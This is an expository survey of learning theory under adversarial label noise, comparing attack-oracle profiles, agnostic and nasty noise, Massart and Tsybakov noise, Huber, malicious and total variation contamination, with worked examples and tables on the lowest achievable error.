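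Suppose 1,000 samples have a rate of 0.01 and 100,000 have a rate of 0.2. Using all of them means setting t = 0.2, which gives 1/101,000 + 0.04, or about 0.04. Using only the cleaner samples gives 1/1,000 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, which is about 36 times smaller. By this formula, the noisier samples would be worth using only if there were 25 or fewer of the cleaner ones.

An adversary can make the noisier samples useless for telling certain distributions apart. For example, a coin might land heads either 37.5% or 62.5% of the time. An adversary who controls a fifth of the flips can turn them all into heads in the first case and all into tails in the second. The expected share of heads is then 50% in both cases, so even 100,000 flips can't distinguish them. At a rate of 0.01, the adversary can't hide such a large difference, and 1,000 flips easily reveal it. Chaudhuri and colleagues base their lower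 bound on this attack, in which the adversary leaves the low-rate samples alone. The attack uses only some of what the adversary is permitted to do, but it still makes the error as large as possible, up to a constant factor.

As an alternative to a cutoff, they give each sample a weight that decreases as its rate rises and eventually reaches zero. With the constants from their proof and the 1,000 clean samples in the example, any sample with a rate above about 0.043 gets zero weight. In simulations with 10,000 samples, both the cutoff and the weights did better than the ordinary mean or median. The weights did slightly better than the cutoff on bounded data but had no clear advantage on bell-curve data.

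A cutoff achieves an error of about f(λ, d) in estimating the mean of a d-dimensional bell curve and in linear regression, provided f(λ, d) is small enough. It is not known whether a better method could reduce the squared error by a factor of up to √d.

A cutoff on β(x) works in fewer cases than a cutoff on λᵢ, because it removes every example from part of the input space. The learner must then extrapolate from the remaining inputs to the missing ones. This is possible for a ReLU unit, where the labels between 0 and 1.8 determine w* if the attacks affect only inputs beyond 1.8. But a classifier's threshold may lie inside the removed region, and then the learner can tell only that it is somewhere in that region.

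### When the profile is unknown

In the example where the labels turn positive at 0.6, suppose that β(x) = 1 on the tenth of the inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. A learner who knows which inputs are exposed can ignore their labels. The true threshold must be in that interval, so guessing 0.55 gives a clean error of at most 0.05.

A learner who knows only the size of the exposed part has more possibilities to consider. The true threshold could be 0.6 if there was no attack, 0.5 if the attack was between 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.7 if it was between 0.6 and 0.7. The best guess is 0.6, which may be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. Not knowing the profile has doubled the worst-case error, and more examples wouldn't reduce it.

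Assuming that every sample has the maximum rate is safe but can waste good data. In the example with 101,000 samples, a learner who knew only that no rate exceeded 0.2 would get the bound of about 0.04 instead of 0.0011. Knowing the average rate of 0.198 would hardly help. Rough knowledge of the individual rates is much more useful. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove guarantees that need only upper bounds on the λᵢ that are correct to within a constant factor, and they suggest estimating these bounds from each source's past performance.

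Estimating β(x) from the labels themselves is circular, because counting the wrong labels near x requires knowing the true ones, which the learner is trying to learn. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) initially assumes that the learner knows upper bounds on the noise rates, and uses them to select examples whose labels can be trusted. It then reweights these examples to correct for selection bias and has people relabel a small share of the noisy ones. A later part of the method does not assume the bounds are known.

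Neural network methods often use a different clue, which is that wrong labels tend to be harder to fit. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that this clue becomes much weaker when noise depends on the input, because many true labels are then as hard to fit as false ones. An adversary can weaken it further by choosing false labels that fit a simple rule, as in the threshold example.

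## Worst-case label noise: the adversary chooses which labels to corrupt

In the attack oracle of Karmakar and colleagues, the attack profile β is part of the setting. Under worst-case label noise, the adversary chooses the profile too, and the only limit is that at most a share η of all the labels may be wrong.

### Before the sample or after it

In agnostic noise, as Blanc defines it, the adversary first picks a function f that disagrees with the target f* on at most a fraction η of inputs. The learner then receives independent examples (x, f(x)), with x drawn from D. The function f may be random, in which case the same input can get different labels on different draws.

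The name comes from agnostic learning, which doesn't assume that any rule in the class is right. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes it as learning from a joint distribution of inputs and labels, with no separate target. In this view, f is the real rule, f* is only the candidate closest to it, and there need not be an adversary. If the best halfspace agrees with 90% of patients' labels, the learner gets the same data as if that halfspace were perfect and an adversary had corrupted the other 10%.

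In the sample version, called nasty classification noise, the adversary sees all n examples with their true labels and then changes up to about ηn of the labels. This model restricts the nasty noise introduced in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) to label changes.

Papers define this budget in two ways. Blanc and Valiant fix it at ηn, rounded down, while Blanc draws it for each sample from a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability η. Agnostic noise at η = 0.1 can corrupt more than 100 of 1,000 labels in nearly half of all samples, so an adversary with a fixed budget of 100 can't always reproduce it. An adversary with a binomial budget can reproduce it, so any learner that withstands nasty classification noise in Blanc's form also withstands agnostic noise at the same rate.

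### An attack oracle with a cap on the average

For yes-or-no labels, agnostic noise of rate η is the attack oracle with an adversary who also picks β, subject to one condition:

average of β(x) over D ≤ η

To prove it, let f be an agnostic adversary's function, and let q(x) be the probability that f(x) differs from f*(x). The average of q is the share of inputs on which f and f* disagree, so it is at most η. Set β(x) = q(x), and let the adversary give the wrong label whenever the coin flip allows it. The oracle then returns the wrong label at each x with probability q(x), independently on every draw, just as f does.

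Conversely, let β be a profile whose average is at most η. If the adversary gives the wrong label with probability a(x) when the coin permits an attack at x, then the label at x is wrong with probability a(x)β(x). This probability is at most β(x), so its average is also at most η. A random function that errs at each x with probability a(x)β(x) is therefore an allowed choice of f, and it produces the same distribution of examples.

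The second half assumes that the adversary fixes a(x) in advance. The attack oracle also lets the adversary react to earlier examples, which can make the labels depend on one another. Such an adversary is still no stronger than one under nasty classification noise with the varying budget. An adversary who sees the whole sample can toss a coin with bias β(x) for each input and imitate every move of the one who reacts, and the number of coins that show 1 has the required binomial distribution.

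The proof also works for numerical labels if the adversary may write any number. When the coin shows 1, the adversary draws from the values that f takes when it differs from f*. A distortion bound θ adds only the requirement that f stay within θ of f*.

A learner that withstands agnostic noise at rate η therefore withstands every fixed profile with an average of at most η, without needing the profile as input. Withstanding one such profile does not guarantee withstanding agnostic noise at the same rate, because a learner may withstand β(x) = 0.1 on all inputs and still fail when β(x) = 1 on a tenth of them.

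*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) studies learners that search an unlabelled pool for inputs in particular directions, some of them rare. With the help of majority votes, its guarantee still holds under Massart noise. But an adversary can concentrate corrupted labels on the rare directions, and whether a similar guarantee is possible under worst-case noise remains open.

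A cap at every input helps only if it is below one half. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) proves that with any cap above one half, learning is as hard as in the agnostic model. The proof adds random noise to the labels of arbitrary data. For a cap of 0.6, it keeps each label with probability 0.2 and otherwise replaces it with a fair coin flip. Whichever rule is the target, each new label is wrong with probability at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the new data satisfy the cap. The added noise shrinks the differences in observed error between rules to a fifth of their size but keeps their order. A learner that finds a nearly optimal rule for the new data therefore also finds one for the original data.

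Tsybakov noise lies between a fixed cap on the probability of a wrong label and a limit on its average. The probability stays below one half but may come close to it on a few inputs. In Diochnos's formulation, the share of inputs where this probability is at least 1/2 − t is at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), for constants A and α. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of inputs have a probability of 0.4 or more, and at most 1% have 0.49 or more.

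### Which functions the adversary can confuse

Suppose the target is one of two functions, f₀ and f₁, that disagree on a share 2η of inputs. Blanc recounts how Bshouty and colleagues make them indistinguishable. The adversary labels each input by f₀ half the time and by f₁ half the time. This mixture disagrees with each function on a share η of inputs, so the adversary can produce it whether the target is f₀ or f₁, and the learner sees the same data in both cases. The attack profile is β(x) = 1/2 where the functions disagree and 0 elsewhere.

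The attack fails if f₀ and f₁ disagree on more than a fraction 2η of inputs. The target disagrees with at most a fraction η of the labels. The other function disagrees with the target on more than 2η of inputs, and corruption can make the labels match it on at most a fraction η of all inputs, so it disagrees with more than η of the labels. With enough data, the learner can tell which function is the target.

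An adversary with the constant profile β(x) = η, where η is below one half, can't make two functions indistinguishable if they disagree on a noticeable share of inputs, because the true label remains the more common one wherever they disagree.

Diochnos gives an example in which inputs are strings of random bits and the true label depends only on the number of ones. The learner picks the rule that best fits the labels, so it takes the majority label for each number of ones. With 100 bits, strings with 49, 50 or 51 ones make up 23.6% of inputs. In a large sample, an adversary can reverse all three majorities by flipping slightly more than half of the labels in each of these groups. This takes less than 12% of all labels, and the learner is then wrong on 23.6% of inputs. Diochnos shows more generally that, for such rules, corrupting a fraction of labels slightly above ε/2 can raise the learner's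 error on clean data to ε or more.

If the labels open to attack are picked at random instead, the same learner tolerates far more corruption. Diochnos proves that choosing the best-fitting rule works for any constant attack probability below one half, given enough examples. At 40%, about 60% of the labels on examples with any given number of ones are still safe from attack, so the adversary can't do the damage it could do by choosing 12% of the labels itself.

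Diochnos calls corruption noise when a random process decides which examples the adversary may corrupt, and poisoning when the adversary picks them, up to a budget. By that definition, nasty classification noise is a poisoning attack despite its name.

### When only a tenth of the inputs are informative

When labels are numerical, an adversary who chooses which ones to corrupt can cause arbitrarily large error. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) shows this using inputs that are single numbers. A share η of inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. The true label is w*·x, where w* is either R or −R. An input of 0 has the label 0 in both cases, so only the labels of inputs equal to 1 depend on the sign of w*.

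An adversary who chooses locations can replace every label at x = 1 with 0. All the labels are then 0, and the learner knows nothing about the sign. If it picks the weight w, its clean squared loss is η(w − w*)². The average of this loss over the two possible values of w* is:

η(w² + R²) ≥ ηR²

The loss is therefore at least ηR² for at least one sign. With η = 0.1, this is 10 when R = 10 and 1,000 when R = 100. More data doesn't lower this bound. The adversary could do the same with half the budget by reversing the sign of half the labels at x = 1, so that R and −R are equally common.

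The adversary can do all of this without seeing the sample, because it only has to commit to the profile β(1) = 1 and β(0) = 0, which has an average of η.

Now suppose that β(x) = 0.1 for every input and the learner has 1,000 examples. About 100 inputs are equal to 1, and about 10 of their labels are open to attack. If the true weight is R, the other 90 or so labels are all R, so the median is R whatever the adversary writes in the 10 it controls. The median could fail only if at least half of the 100 labels were open to attack, which has a probability below one in a trillion.

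In both cases, about 100 of the 1,000 labels are open to corruption. When coin flips determine which ones, about 90 fall on inputs of 0, where a false label gives no false information about w*. Chen and colleagues extend the contrast to many dimensions. When the labels open to corruption are chosen at random, the error of their algorithm, given enough data, depends on ordinary measurement noise and not on R.

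Random locations offer this protection only if the adversary can't change the inputs. Suppose the adversary may rewrite the whole example whenever the coin selects it. Of the 1,000 examples, the adversary can corrupt about 100, and about 90 genuine examples with x = 1 and label R remain. The adversary turns 90 of the corruptible examples into x = 1 with label −R and the other 10 into x = 0 with label 0. The learner sees 90 examples for each sign and again can't tell which sign is correct. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is then also of order ηR².

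An adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt does less harm when the inputs are well spread. If the inputs are Gaussian, two different linear functions agree with probability zero. The true function, with weights w*, fits at least a share 1 − η of the labels, and any other linear function fits at most η, so w* is identifiable for every η below one half. For a ReLU unit, the limit drops to one quarter. The units with weights w* and 2w* both output zero on half of the inputs, so they disagree only on the other half, and an adversary can make them indistinguishable by corrupting half of those labels, which is a quarter of the total.

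Even when w* is identifiable, finding it may take too long. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that finding the function that fits the most points is computationally hard even for linear functions, unless the inputs satisfy extra conditions. They obtain an efficient algorithm by assuming that the locations of the corrupted labels are random.

### Does seeing the sample help?

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan conjectured that an adversary who sees the sample is essentially no stronger than one who commits in advance. They proved this for adversaries who add examples, and for learners that use the data only through estimated averages. Blanc and Valiant later proved it for every type of corruption, if the learner may collect more data.

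Seeing the data helps the adversary when the sample is small. Suppose η = 0.1 and two rules disagree on 22% of inputs, slightly more than the 20% that a committed adversary can hide. A sample of 100 contains 22 such inputs on average, but more than a third of samples contain 20 or fewer. An adversary who sees one of these samples can change 10 labels to make the wrong rule fit at least as well as the true one. In a sample of 10,000, the rules disagree on about 2,200 inputs and almost never on 2,000 or fewer, so 1,000 changes are almost never enough.

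Running the usual algorithm on a random part of a larger sample helps because the adversary must change labels without knowing which examples the learner will use. In the example above, a random 100 of the 10,000 contain on average at least 12 true labels and at most 10 false ones from the region where the rules disagree.

The proof must handle adversaries whose changes depend on the whole sample. Suppose an adversary sees a sample of fair coin flips and may change half of them. It can make the sample all heads or all tails, whichever needs fewer changes, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A random choice between the plans "all heads" and "all tails" produces the same pattern, though no single plan fixed before seeing the sample does. Blanc and Valiant show that, once the learner takes a random part of the sample, any strategy is close to a random choice among such fixed plans. At least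 one of those plans must do at least as much harm as the average.

For yes-or-no labels, a learner that needs n examples against agnostic noise needs on the order of n⁴/γ⁴ examples against nasty classification noise. The adversary's best chance of causing any given outcome, such as a clean error above ε, then differs by at most γ between the two models. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, because each label has only one alternative. If labels can take more values, the bound grows with the square of the logarithm of their number, so it is 1,024 times larger for 32-bit labels than for yes-or-no labels.

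The running time also grows only polynomially, but the bound is far from practical. For n = 100 and γ = 0.1, n⁴/γ⁴ is a trillion. Blanc and Valiant give an example of a task that does require a larger sample, but there the adversary deletes examples. The learner must estimate how many equally likely values a source produces. With k values, repeats start to appear after about √k draws, and a committed adversary can't prevent them. An adversary who sees the sample can delete every value that occurs more than once, and the learner then needs close to k draws. An adversary who only changes labels can't hide repeated inputs this way.

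*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives a sharper answer for the task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. It studies adversaries who corrupt whole examples. A learner facing an adversary who sees the sample and corrupts 10% of it needs at most a constant factor more data than a learner facing one who commits in advance and corrupts 10.1%. The small difference in rate can matter, because for some pairs of distributions a tiny increase in the rate raises the necessary sample size by a polynomial factor.

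An adversary that commits in advance and one that sees the sample first may not be equivalent when they have infinitely many options for each example. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves that some classes of distributions are learnable when the adversary commits in advance to the examples it adds, but not when it sees the sample first. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no labels because the adversary has only two options for each label.

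### Seeing the sample is not choosing the labels

Blanc and Valiant compare each adversary who sees the sample with a committed adversary under the same rules of corruption. Agnostic noise corresponds to nasty classification noise, and in both the adversary chooses the locations. The theorem doesn't turn an adversary limited to random locations into one who can choose them. The example with w* = ±R separates the two powers, here with 1,000 examples and η = 0.1:

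| Who picks the labels | Adversary commits first | Adversary sees the sample first |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, with β(x) = 0.1 everywhere | Median recovers w* | Median recovers w* |
| The adversary, up to 10% | Loss of at least 0.1·R² for one sign | Loss of at least 0.1·R² for one sign |

Moving from left to right in the table doesn't affect whether learning is possible, but moving down makes it impossible. The adversary in Diakonikolas and colleagues' work, in the top right cell, sees all the examples and knows which labels it may corrupt before it changes any. Their algorithm still recovers w* exactly if the inputs are suitably spread.

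The equivalence is also compatible with the gap that Blanc and colleagues found between malicious and nasty noise, because the two correspond to different models in which the adversary commits in advance. Blanc and Valiant show that malicious noise is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to Huber contamination, where the adversary commits to a distribution of false examples. In the corresponding model for nasty noise, the adversary may shift the distribution of examples by a total variation distance of up to η, so it can also remove genuine examples from a chosen region.

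## Huber contamination and its relation to the attack probability

Worst-case label noise limits only the average of β(x), so an adversary can concentrate all its corruption on a few inputs. Huber contamination, an older model from statistics, limits β(x) at every input, provided the inputs stay clean. Peter Huber introduced it in 1964 for a problem without labels, estimating the centre of a bell curve when gross errors affect a small share of the measurements.

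### A coin for each example

Let P be the distribution of clean data and Q any other distribution. Under Huber contamination at rate η, every observation comes from the mixture

(1 − η)·P + η·Q

Under Huber contamination, each observation independently comes from P with probability 1 − η and from Q with probability η. Both the number of outliers and which observations are outliers are therefore random, as *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) points out. The adversary chooses only Q, and does so before seeing any data.

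With labelled data, a draw from P is an input x from D together with its true label f*(x). A draw from Q can be any pair, including one whose input D almost never produces. Most of the statistical literature on Huber contamination lets Q change the inputs as well as the labels, but Chen and colleagues also use the term for an adversary that can change only labels.

A distribution R is a Huber contamination of P at rate η exactly when every event has a probability under R of at least 1−η times its probability under P. This condition is necessary because the clean part of the mixture alone contributes that much. It is also sufficient because, when it holds, (R − (1 − η)·P)/η has no negative values and a total of 1, so it can serve as Q. The adversary can therefore add outliers but can't single out genuine examples for removal. At η = 0.1, for instance, a kind of example that makes up 10% of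 the clean data must still make up at least 9% of the contaminated data.

### Clean inputs: a cap on β(x) everywhere

If the inputs in Q also follow D, only labels can be false, and the adversary can produce exactly the same data as under an attack oracle with β(x) ≤ η for every x.

To write the mixture as an attack oracle, let Q_x be Q's conditional distribution of the label given x. Both parts of the mixture draw x from D, so the coin is independent of x, and we can draw x before flipping the coin. The label is then f*(x) with probability 1−η and a draw from Q_x with probability η, which is an attack oracle with β(x) = η at every input.

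For the other direction, take any profile with a maximum of at most η, and let A_x be the distribution from which the adversary draws its answer when the coin permits an attack at x. When the coin doesn't permit one, which has probability 1−β(x), the oracle returns the true label. Assign 1−η of this probability to the clean part of the mixture and the remaining η−β(x) to Q. At each x, Q then works as follows:

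- with probability (η − β(x))/η, return the true label
- with probability β(x)/η, draw the label from A_x

The two probabilities are nonnegative, because β(x) never exceeds η, and they add up to 1, so Q is a valid distribution. Some of its "outliers" have the true label. The mixture gives the true label with probability (1 − η) + (η − β(x)) = 1 − β(x), plus any contribution from A_x, just as the oracle does.

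The argument still holds when distortion is bounded by θ, because a truthful answer is a shift of zero, which satisfies the bound. It also holds in each round against an adversary who reacts to earlier examples, although the outliers then no longer come from a single fixed Q. Chen and colleagues allow such an adversary, who sees the input and all previous rounds before picking a false label.

For linear regression, *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also describes label contamination with a constant rate as Huber contamination whose outliers have clean inputs. With yes-or-no labels and η below one half, this contamination is Massart noise.

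The rate η of a Huber mixture is thus a maximum, and it can be far above the share of false labels.

### Why a cap on the average is not enough

Suppose instead that β(x) = 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.1, and the adversary can falsify every label in that tenth. If it does, the data contain none of the true examples from that tenth, whereas a Huber mixture at rate 0.1 would contain 90% of them. The data therefore fail the test for a Huber mixture at every rate below 1. Letting Q change inputs doesn't help, because the test already allows any Q.

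The data nevertheless stay close to the clean distribution in total variation distance. The label that the oracle returns for an input can differ from the true one only when the coin shows 1, which happens with probability equal to the average of β(x). The total variation distance between two distributions is at most the probability that paired draws from them differ, so here it is at most 0.1.

An example with two possible inputs, A and B, is enough to check both statements. A makes up 90% of inputs and has the true label −1, while B makes up 10% and has the true label +1. The adversary gives the wrong label whenever it can, and η is 0.1.

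| Example | Clean data | Minimum under Huber | β(A) = 0.05, β(B) = 0.1 | β(A) = 0, β(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| A, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| B, +1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Subtracting the minimum from the observed probabilities and dividing by 0.1 gives Q. For the profile with a maximum of 0.1, Q is 0.45, 0.45, 0 and 0.10 from top to bottom. These are valid probabilities, and the inputs in Q are still 90% A and 10% B. Half of Q's answers at A are true, which is how the mixture accounts for an attack probability of 0.05 rather than 0.1.

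For the profile with β(B) = 1, the same calculation gives 0.9, 0, −0.9 and 1. The total is still 1, but a probability cannot be negative. The distance from the clean data is only 0.1, because the adversary has moved a probability of 0.1 from one label of B to the other.

### Removing examples as well as adding them

Total variation contamination allows any distribution within total variation distance η of P. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) writes such a distribution as

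P − η·Q₁ + η·Q₂

where Q₁ describes what the adversary removes and Q₂ what it adds. Huber contamination is the special case Q₁ = P, in which the removed examples are a representative slice of the clean data. In the example with β(B) = 1, Q₁ consists entirely of B with its true label and Q₂ entirely of B with the false one.

If the inputs stay clean and a function gives the true labels, the total variation distance equals the average probability of a false label. Label-only contamination within distance η is therefore the same as the previous section's attack oracle with an average attack probability of at most η.

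This equality fails when the clean labels contain random noise. Suppose that the clean label of some input is 1 or 3 with equal probability. An adversary who can remove chosen examples needs to change only a tenth of the labels there, all from 1 to 3, to make the split 40% to 60%. An attack oracle needs β(x) = 0.2 for the same effect, because its coin flip does not depend on the label and half the permitted attacks fall on labels that are already 3.

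Blanc and colleagues found a way to turn total variation contamination back into Huber contamination. After the adversary removes a fraction η of the examples, the rest still have true labels, but their inputs follow a different distribution. The final data are therefore a Huber contamination, at rate η, of clean data with this new input distribution. If the adversary changes only labels and β(x) averages η, the new distribution can be that of the unattacked inputs, with density (1 − β(x))·p(x)/(1 − η). In the example with β(B) = 1, this distribution contains only A, and the outliers are all B with the label −1.

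Blanc and colleagues' near-equivalence between malicious and nasty noise requires algorithms that work for every input distribution, because removing examples can change the distribution. Such an algorithm still works on the remaining inputs, and the removed examples can add at most η to its clean error. An algorithm that works only for bell-curve inputs has no such guarantee, because the remaining inputs may not follow a bell curve.

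### What the two caps mean for regression

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues compare seven contamination models for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian label noise. If the attack probability is at most a small constant at every input, a learner with unlimited computing power can estimate w* as accurately as desired with enough samples. If only the average attack probability over inputs is at most that constant, some error remains however large the sample is.

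A single input x shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the label noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the learner must decide whether the slope is 0 or 0.1. At input x, the two label distributions are bell curves with centres 0.1·|x| apart, so their total variation distance is about 0.04·|x|. To make them look identical, the adversary needs an attack probability almost that large, about 0.04 at x = 1 and 0.11 at x = 3.

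For inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the average of this requirement is less than 0.032. An adversary whose attack probability is capped at 0.032 on average can therefore hide the difference at every input, by attacking large inputs more often. If the cap of 0.032 applies at each input instead, the adversary can hide the difference only where |x| is below about 0.83. With enough data, a learner can still determine the slope from the other 41% of inputs. Smaller differences in slope are detectable only at larger inputs, but a large enough sample contains those too.

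Some error also remains under Huber contamination if Q may change the inputs, even if the examples the adversary adds can at most double the number that the clean distribution would supply at any input. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues found that an earlier proof, which claimed the same limit for clean inputs, was flawed because its construction had changed the distribution of the inputs.

Neither Huber contamination with free inputs nor label contamination with an average cap is stronger than the other, because only the Huber adversary can introduce its own inputs and only the label adversary can erase every true example from a region. Total variation contamination allows both.

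### Malicious noise: the adversary moves inputs

Valiant's malicious noise, like Huber contamination, selects each example for corruption independently and with the same probability. The adversary can replace a selected example with any input and any label, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones.

A malicious adversary can imitate a Huber adversary by drawing from Q whenever the coin flip lets it replace an example, so a learner that withstands malicious noise also withstands Huber contamination at the same rate. The malicious adversary can also imitate any attack oracle whose maximum attack probability is at most η, by keeping the input and changing only the label. In *strong* malicious noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and the results of all the coin flips before it chooses any replacements.

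In all these versions, the coin treats every clean input alike, but the cap on β(x) no longer limits the share of false examples at an input in the data the learner receives. Suppose an input has probability p under D, and the adversary moves all its examples there. The false share among examples with that input is then:

η / ((1 − η)·p + η)

At η = 0.1, this share is 53% for an input with p = 0.1 and 92% for one with p = 0.01. The adversary can make wrong labels outnumber correct ones at any input with a probability below η/(1 − η), or about 11%.

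Chen and colleagues' impossibility result for corrupted inputs relies on the adversary's ability to move corrupted examples. In their example, only the labels at x = 1 reveal whether the true weight is R or −R. The adversary moves corrupted examples from x = 0 to x = 1 until half of the labels there are false, which brings back a loss of order ηR². Coin flips still decide which examples are corrupted, but the effect is the same as if the adversary had chosen to corrupt labels at x = 1 and set β(1) = 0.5.

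At η = 0.1, a learner who knows D would notice that x = 1 appears in 18% of the data instead of 10%. It could conclude that someone has tampered with the examples there, but it could not tell which half is genuine.

This attack needs a rare group of inputs that alone carries the information. Results for regression with corrupted inputs therefore assume that the clean inputs are well spread. Even then, minimising absolute errors can fail. The method withstands chosen false labels on nearly 24% of the examples when the inputs are normally distributed and intact. But if a tenth of the data are outliers at x = 8 with the label 8v, it returns the slope v, whatever v is. Each unit that the slope moves towards v reduces the outliers' contribution to the average error by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and increases the clean examples' contribution by at most 0.9 times the average of |x|, which is about 0.72 for normal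 inputs with a standard deviation of 1.

### Nasty noise: the adversary also chooses what to replace

Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and replaces examples of its choice with any inputs and labels. The budget comes in the same two versions as for nasty classification noise. Blanc and colleagues use the binomial version, while *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) uses the fixed limit of ηn and calls the model bounded contamination. When the data have no labels, statisticians call it strong contamination.

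*Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) observes that nasty noise reduces to malicious noise when the sample has only one example. This holds if the number of replacements is independent of the sample. Blanc and colleagues fix only the overall distribution of that number, so the adversary has an advantage even with one example. With inputs A and B as above and η = 0.1, the adversary can replace the example exactly when it is B, because B occurs with probability 0.1.

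A malicious adversary can change inputs, but it is still weaker than one that can choose which examples to corrupt. To discredit a genuine example, it has to add a copy with a false label, and the learner can see that the two conflict. A nasty adversary replaces the genuine example and leaves no contradiction. This difference also explains the factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs. Against such an algorithm, a malicious adversary needs one false copy to cancel a genuine example and another to put the false label in its place, while a nasty adversary needs only one replacement.

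The table compares the models by their limits on β(x), where x is the input that D produced, before any replacement.

| Model | Who chooses the examples | What the adversary may change | Constraint on β(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack oracle with a given profile | Coins with bias β(x) | Label, by at most θ if there is a bound | Fixed in advance |
| Massart noise | Coins | Yes-or-no label | At most η at every input, with η below 1/2 |
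| Huber contamination, clean inputs | Coins | Label | At most η at every input |
| Worst-case label noise, agnostic form | Adversary, before the sample | Label | Average at most η |
| Nasty classification noise | Adversary, after seeing the sample | Label | None; about ηn labels in total |
| Huber contamination | Coins | Input and label, drawn from a fixed Q | At most η at every input |
| Malicious noise | Coins | Input and label, in response to earlier examples | At most η at every input |
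| Total variation contamination | Adversary, before the sample | Input and label | Average at most η |
| Nasty noise | Adversary, after seeing the sample | Input and label | None; about ηn examples in total |

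## The lowest error a classifier can reach under each adversary

Even with unlimited data and computing time, a learner can't always identify the target, because an adversary may be able to make two different targets produce the same data. For yes-or-no labels, this depends on how the noise model limits β(x). If β(x) is capped below one half at every input, the learner can drive the clean error to zero. If only the average of β(x) is capped, the worst-case clean error is at least η, or at least 2η if the classifier may not use randomness.

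### A cap at every input

Suppose that β(x) ≤ η at every input, with η below one half, and let ρ(x) be the probability that the label returned for x is wrong, which is also at most η. The argument for uniform noise then works input by input: each mistake at x costs 1 − 2ρ(x) in observed error, which is at least 1 − 2η. Averaging over all inputs gives, for any classifier h:

P(h(x) ≠ f*(x)) ≤ (observed error of h − observed error of f*) / (1 − 2η)

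The left side is never negative, so no classifier predicts the noisy labels better than the target does. If a classifier's observed error is 0.008 above the target's, its clean error is at most 0.01 when η = 0.1, but the bound rises to 0.4 when η = 0.49.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version in which the true labels may be random, provided that the chance of a flip depends only on the input. This condition can fail when an adversary sees the true label. Suppose 55% of patients with a certain record are ill, and β(x) = 0.1 for that record. An adversary who changes only positive labels leaves 49.5% of the labels positive, so the best prediction of the observed label becomes "healthy". When f* fixes the label of every input, the adversary cannot single out some patients with the same record in this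 way, because they all have the same true label.

To reach zero clean error, the learner must also be able to drive the excess observed error to zero. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, show how fast this happens for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements on n examples. Let V be the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Once n is large enough, the expected excess is at most a constant times:

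V / (n(1 − 2η)) · (1 + ln(n(1 − 2η)²/V))

Halfspaces in ten dimensions have V = 11. Ignoring the constant, the formula gives an excess error of about 0.0013 with 100,000 examples and η = 0.1, and dividing by 1 − 2η gives a clean error of about 0.0017. Without a cap below one half, the general bound on the excess error is of order √(V/n), or about 0.01, and a small excess no longer implies a small clean error. Massart and Nédélec's lower bound shows that no method can improve on their rate by more than the logarithmic factor, and for halfspaces in two or more dimensions even that factor is necessary.

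A cap close to one half makes the inequality weak, even if β(x) is near the cap on only a few inputs. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, avoid this by setting the worst inputs aside and counting them all as possible mistakes. If β(x) is 0.49 on 1% of inputs and 0.1 on the rest, the original inequality turns an excess of 0.001 into a bound of 0.05. Setting aside the 1% gives a bound of 1.25 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011.

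All of this assumes a learner that gets close to the lowest possible observed error, and some popular methods don't. In one of Cannings and colleagues' simulations, 90% of the examples belonged to one class and 30% of the labels were flipped at random. A nearest-neighbour method and a support vector machine approached the lowest achievable error of 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, did very well with clean labels, but with noisy labels its error stayed above the minimum however large the sample was.

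The result also holds only for the error rate. A screening programme might want to flag every patient whose risk exceeds 20%, because missing an illness is worse than a false alarm. If β(x) = 0.3 for some healthy patients, up to 30% of their labels are positive, and a classifier that learns these frequencies will flag them all. Menon and colleagues show that the correct cut-off on the noisy frequencies depends on the flip rate at each input, unless the cut-off is one half.

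### One common input is enough

If only the average of β(x) is capped, at η = 0.1, the adversary can turn the labels on 20% of inputs into coin flips. When two targets disagree only on those inputs, the labels don't reveal which target is true. For example, the targets might disagree only at a single input x₀, which has probability 0.2 and is positive under one target and negative under the other.

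A deterministic classifier must always give x₀ the same label, and is wrong on 20% of inputs if the true target gives x₀ the other label. A randomised classifier can label x₀ positive with probability q each time it appears. Its error is 0.2(1 − q) under the target that labels x₀ positive and 0.2q under the other. These errors add up to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more, and q = 1/2 makes both exactly 0.1. In general, a deterministic classifier has error 2η on one of the targets, while a randomised one can keep its error to η on both.

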